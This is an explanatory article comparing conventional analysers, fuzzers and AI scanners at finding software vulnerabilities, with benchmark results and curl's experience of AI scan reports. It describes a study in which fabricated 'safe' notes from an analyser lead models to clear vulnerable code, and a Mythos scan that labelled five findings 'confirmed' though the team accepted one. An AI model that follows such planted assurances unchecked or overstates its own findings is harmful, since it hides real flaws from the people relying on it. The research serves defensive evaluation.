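# AI vulnerability scanning: known vulnerability patterns and new architectural flaws

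## What scanners look for and what makes a flaw architectural

Vulnerability scanning is the automated search for vulnerabilities, which are faults that let someone break the security of a piece of software. Most vulnerabilities belong to a vulnerability class, a kind of fault that recurs across programs. SQL injection, for instance, occurs wherever a program lets text from an outsider become part of a database command. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, is the public catalogue of these classes. A CVE, by contrast, is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability in one product.

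Three kinds of tool do much of the searching for vulnerabilities. A conventional analyser checks code against hand-written rules and uses no language model. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures. An AI scanner is a language model, alone or with tools, that searches software for vulnerabilities.

### The common claim

Security practitioners often say that scanners reliably catch familiar vulnerabilities but miss new weaknesses in a system's design. Invicti, which sells a scanner that probes running web applications from outside, makes this argument in *What your vulnerability scanner won't find* and distinguishes two kinds of miss. A false negative is a vulnerability that the tool could have reported but did not, perhaps because someone configured it badly. An "undetectable" vulnerability is usually beyond automated scanning altogether. The main example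 is the business logic flaw, where an attacker uses a feature in a way that its designers did not intend. Invicti writes that such flaws are "usually technically no different from valid application behavior".

The line between flaws that scanners can and cannot detect is not sharp. According to Invicti, a scanner may miss a restricted page that an ordinary account can open unless it supports several sets of credentials and someone has set it up to use them. That is a configuration problem, which Invicti lists among the causes of false negatives. Invicti also says an advanced scanner can find vulnerabilities nobody has reported before by provoking the application and observing what it does, so novelty alone would not make a flaw undetectable.

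Veracode's *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST* assigns the classes in the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web application risks, to conventional analysers, one of which Veracode sells. It argues that language models are better at noticing an absent check, where "there's no wrong pattern to match". This implies that AI scanners would be weak on the familiar classes and strong on at least one sort of design omission, which is the opposite of the common claim.

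The evidence for the first half of that is thin. Veracode cites a report in which language models had average pass rates of 15% and 12% on two familiar classes of flaw, cross-site scripting and log injection. The report's overall pass rate, 56%, is for code written by AI systems, so the figures seem to measure how often models write safe code rather than how well they find unsafe code. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since they sell scanners. Invicti's article recommends building a security programme around its kind of tool, and Veracode's closes by announcing a partnership with a vendor of AI scanning. Neither article reports a test of one tool on both kinds of flaw.

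Two studies make a related claim about language models. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) graded five models on Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of skills from education research that runs from recall up to evaluation and creation. The models did well at recall and basic identification of vulnerabilities, and much worse at system-level evaluation and creative design. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) likewise concludes that models excel at surface patterns but remain unreliable for full audits. However, it tested models on finding every vulnerability in files that held several, and left logic-level flaws to future work. The models failed to list many familiar faults in one long file, which is a task scanners are supposed to do well. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

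### How a conventional analyser traces untrusted input

CodeQL, for example, an analyser from the code-hosting company GitHub, first turns a program into a data flow graph, according to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*. The nodes are the parts of the program that carry values when it runs, and the edges show how values can move between them. In the expression "x or y", an edge leads from x to the whole expression, because the whole expression may take the value of x.

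Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint tracking also follows values derived from it. After y = x + 1, y no longer equals x, but an outsider who controls x can influence y, so the analyser marks y as tainted too. It does the same with the result of joining a tainted string to another string.

A person then has to list the sources, where untrusted data enters, and the sinks, the operations where it does harm. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) works through a query for SQL injection in Python. The source is a web request, the sink is the first argument of the function that sends a command to the database, and the analyser reports every path in the graph from one to the other. Semgrep, another analyser, has rules with the same parts under similar names, plus "sanitizers", the steps that make untrusted data safe. It doesn't report a path that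 passes through a sanitizer.

The analysis depends on those lists. CodeQL ships with hundreds of sources and sinks for common libraries, but if nobody has described a library, data passes through it unnoticed. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for SQL injection, notes that an analyser can miss a flaw because the program may reach the database through a custom function that the analyser does not recognise. False alarms arise when the analyser fails to recognise that the program validates its input properly. GitHub lists further difficulties with the graph itself: a library's source code may be unavailable, some function calls have no fixed target until the program runs, and two names may refer to the same piece of memory.

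The results of this labour can be reused. Variant analysis starts from one known vulnerability, models its source and sink, and searches for the same pattern elsewhere. A GitHub researcher describes a codebase with over twenty variants of a single vulnerability, and the company's tooling can run one query across a thousand projects. GitHub also says that CodeQL can detect most existing vulnerabilities in a codebase, but it heavily qualifies this claim by limiting it to those that static analysis (analysis without running the program) can detect.

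### How fuzzing uses a crash as its oracle

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) reduces the many kinds of fuzzer to one loop. The fuzzer picks a configuration, which often includes a sample input, and generates test cases from it, for example by changing some of the bytes. It runs the program on each case, and an oracle decides whether the run exposed a fault. The fuzzer may then update its stock of samples, typically by keeping inputs that reached new parts of the code, and the loop repeats until time runs out.

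The classic oracle is a crash. When a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, the operating system may stop it, and the fuzzer only has to detect the crash. The fuzzer doesn't need a description of what the program is for. A crash in a video player looks the same from outside as a crash in a payroll system, so the same oracle works for both.

Many memory errors do not crash the program immediately, so developers compile in sanitizers when fuzzing. These are extra checks that turn a silent error into a crash, and are unrelated to the sanitizers in taint tracking. *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) lists the common ones: AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes beyond the end of a buffer, MemorySanitizer catches the use of uninitialised memory, and ThreadSanitizer catches certain conflicts between parallel tasks. Programmers can get the same effect by adding assert statements, which stop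 the program when a stated condition is false.

Fuzzers therefore look for crashes by convention, not because the method is limited to them. Manès and colleagues point out that fuzzing can test any security policy that can be checked by observing an execution. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes some oracles that go further than general validity checks. A differential oracle compares two programs that implement the same specification. A metamorphic oracle checks a known relation between inputs. For example, shuffling a list before sorting it should not change the result. But someone has to supply the second program or the relation. Without either, a fuzzer falls back on fatal signals, which may miss logical or silent bugs that do not immediately disrupt the system, according to *A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (2025).

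### How an AI scanner reads code

To use a language model as a scanner, an operator gives it source code and an instruction to look for vulnerabilities, and the model writes a report. If the code is too long for the model's input, either a program around the model or the model itself, using search tools, chooses which files to load. With further tools, the model can compile the software, write a test and run it.

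An AI scanner can do this without a list of sources and sinks because its model was trained on a great deal of code and writing about vulnerabilities. It can also use function names, comments and neighbouring routines as evidence of what a program is meant to do, which helps it flag something that is missing. Veracode gives the example of a web service that looks up a record by its number without checking that the person asking is allowed to see it.

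An AI scanner can't guarantee coverage. According to Veracode, models "sample" and "infer" instead of reading every line. The company says they may assume that an earlier step makes a query safe without checking it, and that a second scan may give different results. Veracode sells an alternative to AI scanning, and "sample" is imprecise, since a model processes all the text in its input. Unlike a graph search, though, a model isn't guaranteed to follow every path through that text.

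An AI scanner has no built-in way to verify its findings, so a test, a proof or a person must confirm them. Some operators instead run a rule-based tool before the model. According to Veracode, the Government of Alberta scanned 466 million lines of code this way. A rules engine flagged known patterns, and Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed the flags in context. Veracode presents this as its strongest evidence for combining the two. But if Claude saw only what the engine had flagged, it could not have found a missing check that matched no known pattern, and Veracode recommends language models for their ability to find such flaws.

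### Implementation bugs, logic bugs and architectural flaws

The distinction between bugs in code and flaws in design is older than AI scanners. Code without bugs can still be insecure if the design is flawed. In *Getting Past the Bug Parade* (2008), Gary McGraw argued that security defects are of these two kinds. His typical bug is a call to gets(), a C function that can cause an overflow because it accepts input of any length. A reviewer can find it by searching for the call. His typical flaw is susceptibility to an attacker in the middle, who intercepts what two parties send each other. He wrote that reviewers rarely discover this kind of flaw in code and find it in design reviews instead.

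McGraw wrote that flaws made up half of all security defects in his own experience and in Microsoft's, but he gave no count. He also wrote that the search for flaws "cannot be automated with scanning tools", at a time when his company, Cigital, did this work for customers. McGraw (2023) was less categorical in the talk *Avoiding the Top Ten Software Security Flaws*, saying that automation of flaw finding had "barely begun". He pointed to a product that applies rules to a system diagram, made by a firm whose technical advisory board he chaired.

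Perhaps the most useful way to tell a bug from an architectural flaw is by where the repair goes. Peterson (2006) observed in *Bugs and flaws* that a programmer can and should fix a bug locally, while a flaw may need a countermeasure at another level of abstraction. An implementation bug, then, is a fault in particular lines of code. An architectural flaw is a fault in how a system's parts, trust and checks fit together, and it is present even if each part works as written.

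A logic bug is behaviour that breaks a rule specific to the program, usually without a crash. The fault can lie in the implementation or the architecture. For example, a shop might accept the same discount code twice. If the cause is one wrong comparison, the logic bug is also an implementation bug. It is architectural if the cause is that the basket and the payment system keep separate records of used codes, with nothing to keep them consistent.

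MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of architectural concepts helps architects to see what can go wrong with each security measure, such as authenticating users or validating input. It groups weaknesses by the measure they undermine and does not separate implementation bugs from design flaws. For example, it lists the confused deputy, a design problem in which a program passes on someone else's request as though it were its own, under "Identify Actors", and SQL injection, a textbook implementation bug, under "Validate Inputs".

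*A Catalog of Security Architecture Weaknesses*, by Santos, Tarrit and Mirakhorli, sorts CWE entries by whether they are architectural. Four people independently classified 727 entries, disagreed about 84 and settled those by discussion. They judged 224 to be architectural and assigned each one of three causes. Omission means the designer left out a necessary measure. Commission means the designer chose a wrong one, such as a login check that runs only in the user's own copy of the program, where the user can remove it. Realization means the measure was right but the programmers implemented it incorrectly.

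Their counts by cause total 143 realization weaknesses, 45 omissions and 36 commissions. Nearly two thirds of the "architectural" entries therefore concern sound measures that were badly coded. If an architectural flaw has to survive even when every part works as written, most of the 143 drop out, leaving about 81 entries, or 11% of the 727. This percentage is a share of classes and doesn't measure how common each one is in practice. The line between design and coding flaws can also shift over time. Santos, Tarrit and colleagues note in *An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities* that the implementation of a security measure can deteriorate, so a system may lose a protection its designers included.

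### A fault as a broken invariant

An invariant is a rule that must hold whenever the program runs. Let Runs(S) be the set of all possible runs of a system S, including those that an attacker provokes, and let I be an invariant. Then S has a fault with respect to I exactly when

∃ t ∈ Runs(S) : t violates I

or, in words, when at least one possible run t breaks the rule. To show that S has no such fault, one has to show that every run obeys I. Some rules about secrecy compare two runs, for example by requiring that a change in a secret make no visible difference to an outsider. In those cases t stands for a pair of runs.

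A fuzzer tries some members of Runs(S) and uses an oracle to check them against I. If the oracle is correct, any violation it finds is real, but finding none doesn't prove that the untried runs satisfy I. A conventional analyser works on a graph that approximates Runs(S). It raises false alarms because the graph contains some paths that no run takes, and it misses violations because the graph omits some paths that runs do take.

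It also shows what a tool's makers can prepare in advance. For memory errors, I requires each read or write to fall inside memory that the program currently holds for that purpose. Because this rule is the same for every program, someone can write it once, as a sanitizer, for everyone else to use. SQL injection is nearly as easy to prepare for. The rule that untrusted input must never change the structure of a database command applies to any program with a database, but people still have to describe each library's sources and sinks.

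An architectural flaw breaks a rule specific to one system. For example, "Only the owner may close an account" suits some banks but not one whose staff may close accounts after a customer dies. The rule may appear in a design document or a test, or it may exist only in the memories of engineers who disagree about what it is. No vendor can therefore ship a ready-made check for it. Running the same model with and without the written rule could test how much this matters to an AI scanner.

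### Two examples side by side

The first example is a staff directory on the web. A visitor types a name, and the program joins that text to a fixed piece of SQL and sends the result to the database. If the text contains characters with special meaning in SQL, the database may read part of it as a command.

The second example is a bank with two services. The front service handles logins and forwards each request, with an account number, to the account service, which returns the account's details. Each service's engineers believe the other service checks that the customer owns the account, so neither service checks. A customer who logs in properly and asks for somebody else's account number receives that person's details.

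A conventional analyser handles the directory as GitHub's tutorial prescribes. The visitor's text is a source, joining the strings propagates taint, the database call is a sink, and nothing in between makes the text safe. The analyser can report the line that joins the strings. A programmer fixes the vulnerability by replacing that line with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately.

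The same query should find nothing in the bank's code, because the account service already uses parameterised SQL queries. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorization, includes a small example of this kind, in which a function avoids SQL injection but returns employee records to anyone who requests them. A fuzzer with a crash oracle should also find nothing, because the login is valid, the account number exists, the database responds, and both services keep running normally.

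The bank's front service must forward requests only from customers who have logged in, and its account service must return the requested account whenever the caller has confirmed ownership. Both services always meet these specifications, so no line of code is wrong on its own, but the specifications together do not ensure that only owners see their accounts. If the bank replaced the front service with one that checks ownership, the account service would become safe with no change to its code, so its earlier insecurity cannot have been a property of that code. Engineers could repair the original system by adding a line to either service, and choosing which one is a design decision.

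There is no universal rule for cases like this, but once somebody has decided that the account service is responsible for the ownership check, an engineer could write a rule for this bank that requires every path from an incoming request to an account lookup to pass through that check. Veracode's conclusion that "there's no rule to write" therefore goes too far. McGraw reported in 2008 that custom rules like this were finding defects that looked as much like flaws as like bugs. A fuzzer could also catch the problem, using two test customers and an assertion that neither ever receives the other's details, but with either method a person has to state the invariant first.

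An AI scanner might report the missing check without being given the rule, since account ownership is easy to guess from the code. But if it were given only the account service, it would have to issue the same warning for the insecure bank and for the bank with the better front service, and the second warning would be false. MITRE makes the same point about automated tools that look for missing authorization, since some functions are open to everyone by design. The CWE rates source-code analysers as highly effective at finding SQL injection but only partially effective at finding missing authorization, for which it rates design review as highly effective. These ratings come from a survey published in 2014, so they do not cover AI scanners.

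### Where a flaw lies and how new it is

The phrase "new architectural flaw" combines two separate questions, where the fault lies and how new it is. A flaw may be a new instance, meaning a previously unreported vulnerability in a known class, or it may belong to a new class, meaning a kind of vulnerability that nobody had described before. The bank's flaw is a new instance because nobody has reported it, but missing authorization has had a CWE entry for years, and McGraw calls forgetting to authenticate the user the easiest flaw in the world.

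| | Already reported | New instance of a known class | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In particular lines** | A SQL injection with a CVE | The staff directory | SQL injection when someone first described it |
| **In the arrangement of parts** | A missing authorization check with a CVE | The two bank services | HTTP desync attacks, where servers disagree about where a web request ends, when someone first described them |

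The right-hand column depends on the date. The oldest source on SQL injection in MITRE's entry is a magazine article from December 1998, so a scanner that found one in 1997 would have found a new kind of flaw, though finding one is routine today. Design flaws also go from new to known. In a message to a secure coding mailing list, McGraw (2011) described one group of flaws as those already on "the list", such as attacker-in-the-middle attacks, and another as ambiguities in specifications. His 2023 method for reviewing designs treats the two separately. Reviewers apply a checklist of known attacks, a step he thinks a tool can automate, and then look for attacks that follow from how the system works.

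Variant analysis applies to the middle column and works best in the upper row, where a pattern in the code marks the fault. Vendors that advertise "zero-day" detection, meaning the discovery of vulnerabilities that nobody has disclosed or patched, are usually referring to this cell. Success there is useful, but it doesn't show how well a scanner handles the lower row or the right-hand column.

Public records also fill the grid unevenly. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub's security advisories for open-source software that incorporates language models. The advisories record the code defect but often omit the architectural pathway that makes it exploitable. Cases in a benchmark drawn from such records will therefore tend to fall in the upper row, even when the design was partly at fault.

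## Language models and conventional analysers on 265 catalogued vulnerabilities

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran eleven tools on software that contained 265 known flaws from the CWE catalogue. The most successful, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, found 192 (72%). No conventional analyser found more than CodeQL, which found 37 (14%).

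### Eleven tools and eight classes

Four of the tools are conventional analysers. Besides CodeQL and Semgrep, Li and colleagues ran SpotBugs, which checks compiled Java programs, and Clang Static Analyzer, which simulates paths through C and C++ code.

Five specialised tools use a language model within a fixed procedure. IRIS has a model label a project's sources and sinks, passes the labels to CodeQL, and has the model review the paths that CodeQL reports. INFERROI has a model mark the statements that acquire or release a resource, then searches the program for paths that acquire a resource without releasing it. RepoAudit and LLMDFA use a model to trace data through the code, and KNighter uses one to turn past bug fixes into new checkers for Clang Static Analyzer.

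The other two tools, Claude Code (running the model Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), are general coding agents with no built-in security procedure. An agent can search files, run commands and choose what to read next.

The vulnerabilities came from three existing benchmarks, with 110 cases in C or C++ and 155 in Java. Each tool scanned whole projects, and only for the vulnerability classes it supports. Li and colleagues switched on only the relevant rules in the conventional analysers and told the agents in the prompt which class to look for. They also disabled the agents' internet search. A tool scored a hit only if it reported the point in the code that the benchmark marks as vulnerable.

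All eight classes come from the CWE catalogue, and Li and colleagues chose them partly because existing tools support them. Flaws in each class break a rule that is the same for every program, such as "release the memory you allocate". The benchmark therefore can't measure how well a tool finds architectural flaws. It contains no access-control flaws, for example. Its answer key lists points in the code, so a report of a flaw in how two components trust each other would match nothing and might count as a false alarm.

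### Recall by class

The table gives each tool's recall, rounded to whole percentages. The first three classes are C and C++ cases, and the rest are Java. Li and colleagues ran most specialised tools with two models, and the table uses whichever did better.

| Class | Cases | Codex | Claude Code | Best specialised tool | Best conventional analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (CWE-401) | 50 | 68% | 80% | 0% | 6% (CodeQL) |
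| Use of memory after its release (CWE-416) | 25 | 40% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Use of a null pointer (CWE-476) | 35 | 63% | 46% | 6% (RepoAudit) | 34% (CodeQL) |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 49 | 76% | 90% | 49% (IRIS) | 33% (CodeQL, SpotBugs) |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 11 | 18% | 45% | 18% (IRIS) | 18% (SpotBugs) |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 28 | 50% | 64% | 39% (IRIS) | 4% (CodeQL) |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 17 | 41% | 88% | 35% (IRIS) | 12% (SpotBugs) |
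| Unreleased resource (CWE-772) | 50 | 78% | 90% | 66% (INFERROI) | 10% (CodeQL) |

These results go against the claim that scanners reliably catch familiar classes of vulnerability, at least for conventional analysers, and against Veracode's advice to leave those classes to such tools. CodeQL, Semgrep and SpotBugs all looked for cross-site scripting but together found one of the 28 cases, while Claude Code found 18.

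The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the analysers. Many of the benchmark's flaws survived until somebody disclosed them. If a project already ran an analyser, its developers had probably fixed what the analyser could find. The models may also have seen these flaws in training, since the descriptions and patches are public. Li and colleagues read the agents' session logs and found no explicit reliance on CVE records or patches, but a model could recognise a famous bug without mentioning it. The researchers also ran each model configuration only once, so small gaps between tools may be due to chance.

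The agents were also unreliable on some types of vulnerability. Both missed more than half of the use-after-release cases, and Codex found only two of the eleven command injections. Their findings overlapped heavily, so running both would help less than the separate scores suggest.

A stronger model did little to improve the specialised tools. RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 found two of the 110 flaws in C and C++, while Codex found 66 with the same model. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS, it found 33 of 105 flaws instead of 43, although its warnings also fell from 801 to 443. They attribute the poor results to the tools' rigid procedures. For example, RepoAudit requires its model to describe paths in a set format, and a later step often fails to parse the description or receives an incomplete path.

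### Why describing a project's functions helped

Li and colleagues attribute 40 of Codex's 44 misses in C and C++, and 40 of Claude Code's 45, to the agent's failure either to recognise the relevant functions or to examine the places where the program calls them.

In one example, a function allocates a message by calling the project-specific function nlmsg_new, then returns on one branch without releasing the message, which leaks memory. Both agents searched the file, which has more than 17,000 lines, by keyword for functions that allocate memory, and neither picked out nlmsg_new. The flaws that the agents missed tended to be in longer files. IRIS and INFERROI didn't show this pattern, probably because they work from a compact graph of the program.

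Li and colleagues gave four tools a correct list of each project's allocation and release functions and reran them on the 50 memory leaks. CodeQL found 28 leaks, up from 3; RepoAudit found 24, up from 0; Codex found 45, up from 34; and Claude Code found 48, up from 40.

To find a leak, a tool starts at an allocation and looks for a path to the end of the function on which nothing releases the memory. Unless the tool can recognise that nlmsg_new allocates memory, it never starts the search. The agents can often infer this from a function's name or code, while CodeQL depends on its list. When CodeQL had the correct list, Claude Code's lead over it shrank from 37 cases to 20, so a good part of the lead came from working out what the project's functions do.

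Even with the list, CodeQL still missed 22 leaks, partly because its built-in queries mainly follow memory that belongs to a local variable. When the code stores the memory in a larger structure, the queries treat it as memory that another part of the program will release. Claude Code also made a mistake that no list would prevent. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, it classified a path as safe because the function releases the memory further down, but on that path the function returns before reaching the release.

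Some specialised tools build their own lists of sources and sinks. LLMDFA infers its list from a few examples in its prompt, and nearly all its misses came from inferred functions that didn't match the project's real ones. IRIS did better by going through every function the project defines or imports.

### False alarms in live projects

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel. This test estimates the false discovery rate, the share of a tool's warnings that are wrong. It can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the code contains.

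Most tools had a very high rate of false warnings. CodeQL's was 86% on C and C++ and 77% on Java, and the other conventional analysers ranged from 86% to 100%. The specialised tools ranged from 79% to 100%. Claude Code's rates were 74% and 82%. Codex did far better, with 9% and 32%, but it issued only 44 warnings. Of these, 35 identified real flaws, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. Codex averaged 32 tool calls per warning, against Claude Code's 21.

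Codex's low rate needs a second look because Codex itself inspected the code behind 6,442 sampled warnings, including its own, and decided whether each was real. Li and colleagues checked 621 of those decisions by hand and agreed with 94%. From each tool on each project, they drew up to five warnings judged real and up to five judged false. Codex never had more than four judged real on one project, and 621 is the total they would reach by taking every warning this rule allowed. They therefore seem to have checked all 35 of the Codex warnings judged real, so bias towards its own reports is an unlikely explanation for the low rate. They still disagreed with about 35 decisions across all the tools, and a handful of disagreements about Codex's own warnings would raise its rate noticeably.

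CodeQL's worst result, on the multimedia project gpac, shows how an unwritten rule can cause false alarms. It issued 6,345 warnings about null pointers, and 4,827 of them came from one habit of gpac's programmers. Some gpac functions never return a null pointer when used as intended, so the programmers don't check for one when they call them. CodeQL had no access to this rule, so it flagged any caller that skipped the check.

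### What caused 5,896 false alarms

Li and colleagues sorted the 5,896 false alarms by cause. In 3,734 of them (63%), the tool had misclassified a point in the program, usually by treating harmless code as dangerous. IRIS, for instance, labelled Map.put(), which stores a value in an ordinary Java lookup table, as a sink. In another 861 (15%), the tool didn't follow the data far enough across functions or files. In 543 (9%), it missed a relevant step, such as a check or a release.

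The 63% figure partly reflects which tools issued the most warnings. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the false alarms, nearly a third, and 1,640 of those were misjudged points. For CodeQL, the most common cause was truncated context, at 36%. The sorting method also makes misjudged points more likely to be recorded as the cause, because the labellers checked for that error first and stopped at the first cause that fitted. Codex did most of this labelling too, and human checkers agreed with it in 88% of 425 cases.

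One of Claude Code's false alarms shows how truncated context leads to errors. In the Linux kernel, the function create_cache allocates memory and records it in pool, a structure that its caller, zs_create_pool, passes in. On one path create_cache returns early without releasing the memory, and Claude Code reported a leak there. However, zs_create_pool checks whether create_cache failed, and if so, its error-handling code calls zs_destroy_pool, which releases the memory by calling destroy_cache.

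Whether the early return in create_cache is safe depends on the caller, as with the bank's account service, so a tool can't judge it from the function alone. Memory leaks are a very familiar class of flaw, but in this case the tool has to know which part of the program is responsible for cleaning up.

### Telling a vulnerable function from its patched version

Li and colleagues' recall figures measure how often a tool flagged the right place, but not whether it would have stopped flagging that place after a fix. A tool that flags every unusual use of memory would score well on recall even if it could barely distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code.

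In a paired test, the model separately sees two versions of one function, one from before a security fix and one from after. It should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. It can get both right, flag both, clear both, or get both backwards. A model that flags everything has perfect recall but gets no pairs right. If a model flags each version at random with probability q, it gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%.

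The four outcomes also give a simple measure of whether a model can tell the versions apart:

share right − share backwards = share of vulnerable versions flagged − share of patched versions flagged

This difference is zero for a model that can't distinguish them, however readily it flags code.

Early results were poor. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) trained six models on a standard dataset and tested them on vulnerable functions and their patched versions. On average the models did worse than random guessing. Mislabelled data explains part of this. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined 50 functions labelled vulnerable in Risse and Böhme's paired dataset and judged that only 36% were.

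Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, which includes over 5,000 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 13% of the test pairs right, against 23% for random guessing. The researchers concluded that it was no better than chance, which is slightly harsh. GPT-4 gave both versions the same verdict in 79% of pairs, which keeps the share of correct pairs low. It got 8% backwards, about five points fewer than it got right. That is still very weak, but these models are now several generations old.

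GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, the models behind Li and colleagues' agents, are no longer their companies' newest either. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5, and stronger ones have followed. The test used 64 pairs with use-after-release flaws and gave the models extracts, not whole projects. All three models judged 59% or 60% of the functions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-5.5 flagged both versions in 44% of pairs. The published rates imply that it got about 25% of pairs right and 5% backwards, a difference of 20 points. The newer models clearly detected something about the flaws, but GPT-4's 5-point difference came from other functions, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress.

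Their explanations were worse than their verdicts. The three models named the correct class for only 13% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a particular CVE, in 44% of its answers, and human experts judged 61% of the claims they checked to be wrong. It flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version of one Linux function, citing the same CVE each time. It seems to have recognised a famous function without testing whether the flaw was still there. Hu and colleagues then ran an automated checker on structured explanations from Sonnet 5 and five other models, and found that reasoning errors were about as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones.

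However, it may be impossible to tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that vulnerable functions are often vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and that many safe functions would be vulnerable with a different caller. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues' models flagged 75% of the functions with unreleased resources and 73% of the safe ones, since the release may happen in code that the model can't see. An agent with access to the whole project could check that code. Running Codex and Claude Code on the patched version of each project in Li and colleagues' benchmark would show whether they do.

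### How models treat an analyser's notes

Many AI scanners receive an analyser's output along with the code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) used PrimeVul pairs to test what models do when that output is false.

They built a small analyser that writes notes on a function's risky operations, listing the checks that protect each one and any that are missing. They then asked models to audit the same functions with true notes and with fabricated ones. The fabricated notes were either false assurances, which listed the missing check as present in a vulnerable function, or false alarms, which listed the check added by the fix as missing from a patched function. The model could refute either kind by reading the function. One false assurance cited a check on line 12, where the code only returned an error value.

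True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances about the same operations reduced deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions to 64%, from 75% with true notes, and reduced detection by 19 points for two other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led the model to locate the supposedly missing check.

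Accuracy can mislead here, because a false alarm can't push a model much further if it already flags nearly everything. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

Liu and Gao computed the assurance part on vulnerable functions and the alarm part on patched ones. The measure, A, is zero if models follow both kinds of note equally and positive if they follow assurances more. Liu and Gao devised it after seeing results from four model configurations, then fixed their prediction before testing seven new models. A averaged 0.16 across those seven, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

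The models seem to have accepted assurances mainly because they didn't check them. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. An assurance gives a model less reason to examine the code than an alarm does. One exception was qwen-plus, which disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms.

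*Trusting the Tool* tested only models from four Chinese companies, most of them without extended reasoning. All were given single functions with notes from a purpose-built analyser. A related study, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), tested eight models on PrimeVul, including the American models GPT 5.2 and Sonnet 4.6, the latter of which powered Claude Code in Li and colleagues' study. Liu and Gao report that labels such as "marked SAFE" affected all eight, but mainly by changing how readily they flagged code.

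In a scanner that combines an analyser with a model, the analyser's guarantees may therefore be riskier than its alarms. The rules engine in the Government of Alberta's scan passed on alarms, which is safer. A pipeline that also passed on guarantees that certain inputs were safe would be riskier, because a wrong guarantee could hide a real flaw.

Warning the model in the prompt did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points in an initial test, but by a statistically insignificant 7 points on new functions. It worked better to check every note against the code in a separate request, then give the audit the notes and a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and could have been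 due to chance.

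## Repeated AI scans of the curl source code

Unlike a benchmark of catalogued flaws, a scan of live software can show whether a scanner finds vulnerabilities that nobody has reported, provided that someone competent judges the results. The program curl, which transfers data over networks and runs on more than twenty billion devices, is an unusually well-documented case. Its creator and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes what AI scanners report about it and what became of each report.

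Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the project's security team investigates every report and accepts or rejects it. This case uses the team's verdict as the oracle for whether a reported problem is a vulnerability. The policy also gives examples of problems that don't count. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the team had seven experienced maintainers in 2025, who could spend days assessing one report.

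### The Mythos scan of May 2026

By May 2026 curl's developers had run conventional analysers and fuzzers for years. They had also used three AI scanners: OpenAI's Codex Security and tools from the security companies AISLE and ZeroPath. Over eight to ten months the AI scanners had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, and Stenberg estimated that a dozen or more of their findings had become CVEs.

A later scan used Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company at first gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access, but after some delays another person ran the scan for him and sent him the report. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Paganini (2026) reports in *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* that Stenberg found the word amusing because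 the AI had confirmed them itself. The curl team accepted one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team judged the remaining one to be an ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded from this and the earlier scans that AI scanners are "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any conventional analyser, but that they find established kinds of error. Nobody at curl had seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability.

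He also said that AI scanners can do things older tools can't. They can detect mismatches between comments and the code's behaviour. They can use knowledge of the network protocols curl implements to flag code that seems to contradict a specification, and knowledge of third-party libraries to detect where curl misuses one. They can also check code for platforms and configurations on which the curl team can't run its analysers. They usually produce a good explanation of a flaw and often a patch, though the patch is rarely a complete fix.

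Comments, protocol specifications and library manuals contain rules the code is supposed to follow, and a language model can use these rules without anyone encoding them first. This probably explains a good part of the gap Stenberg saw.

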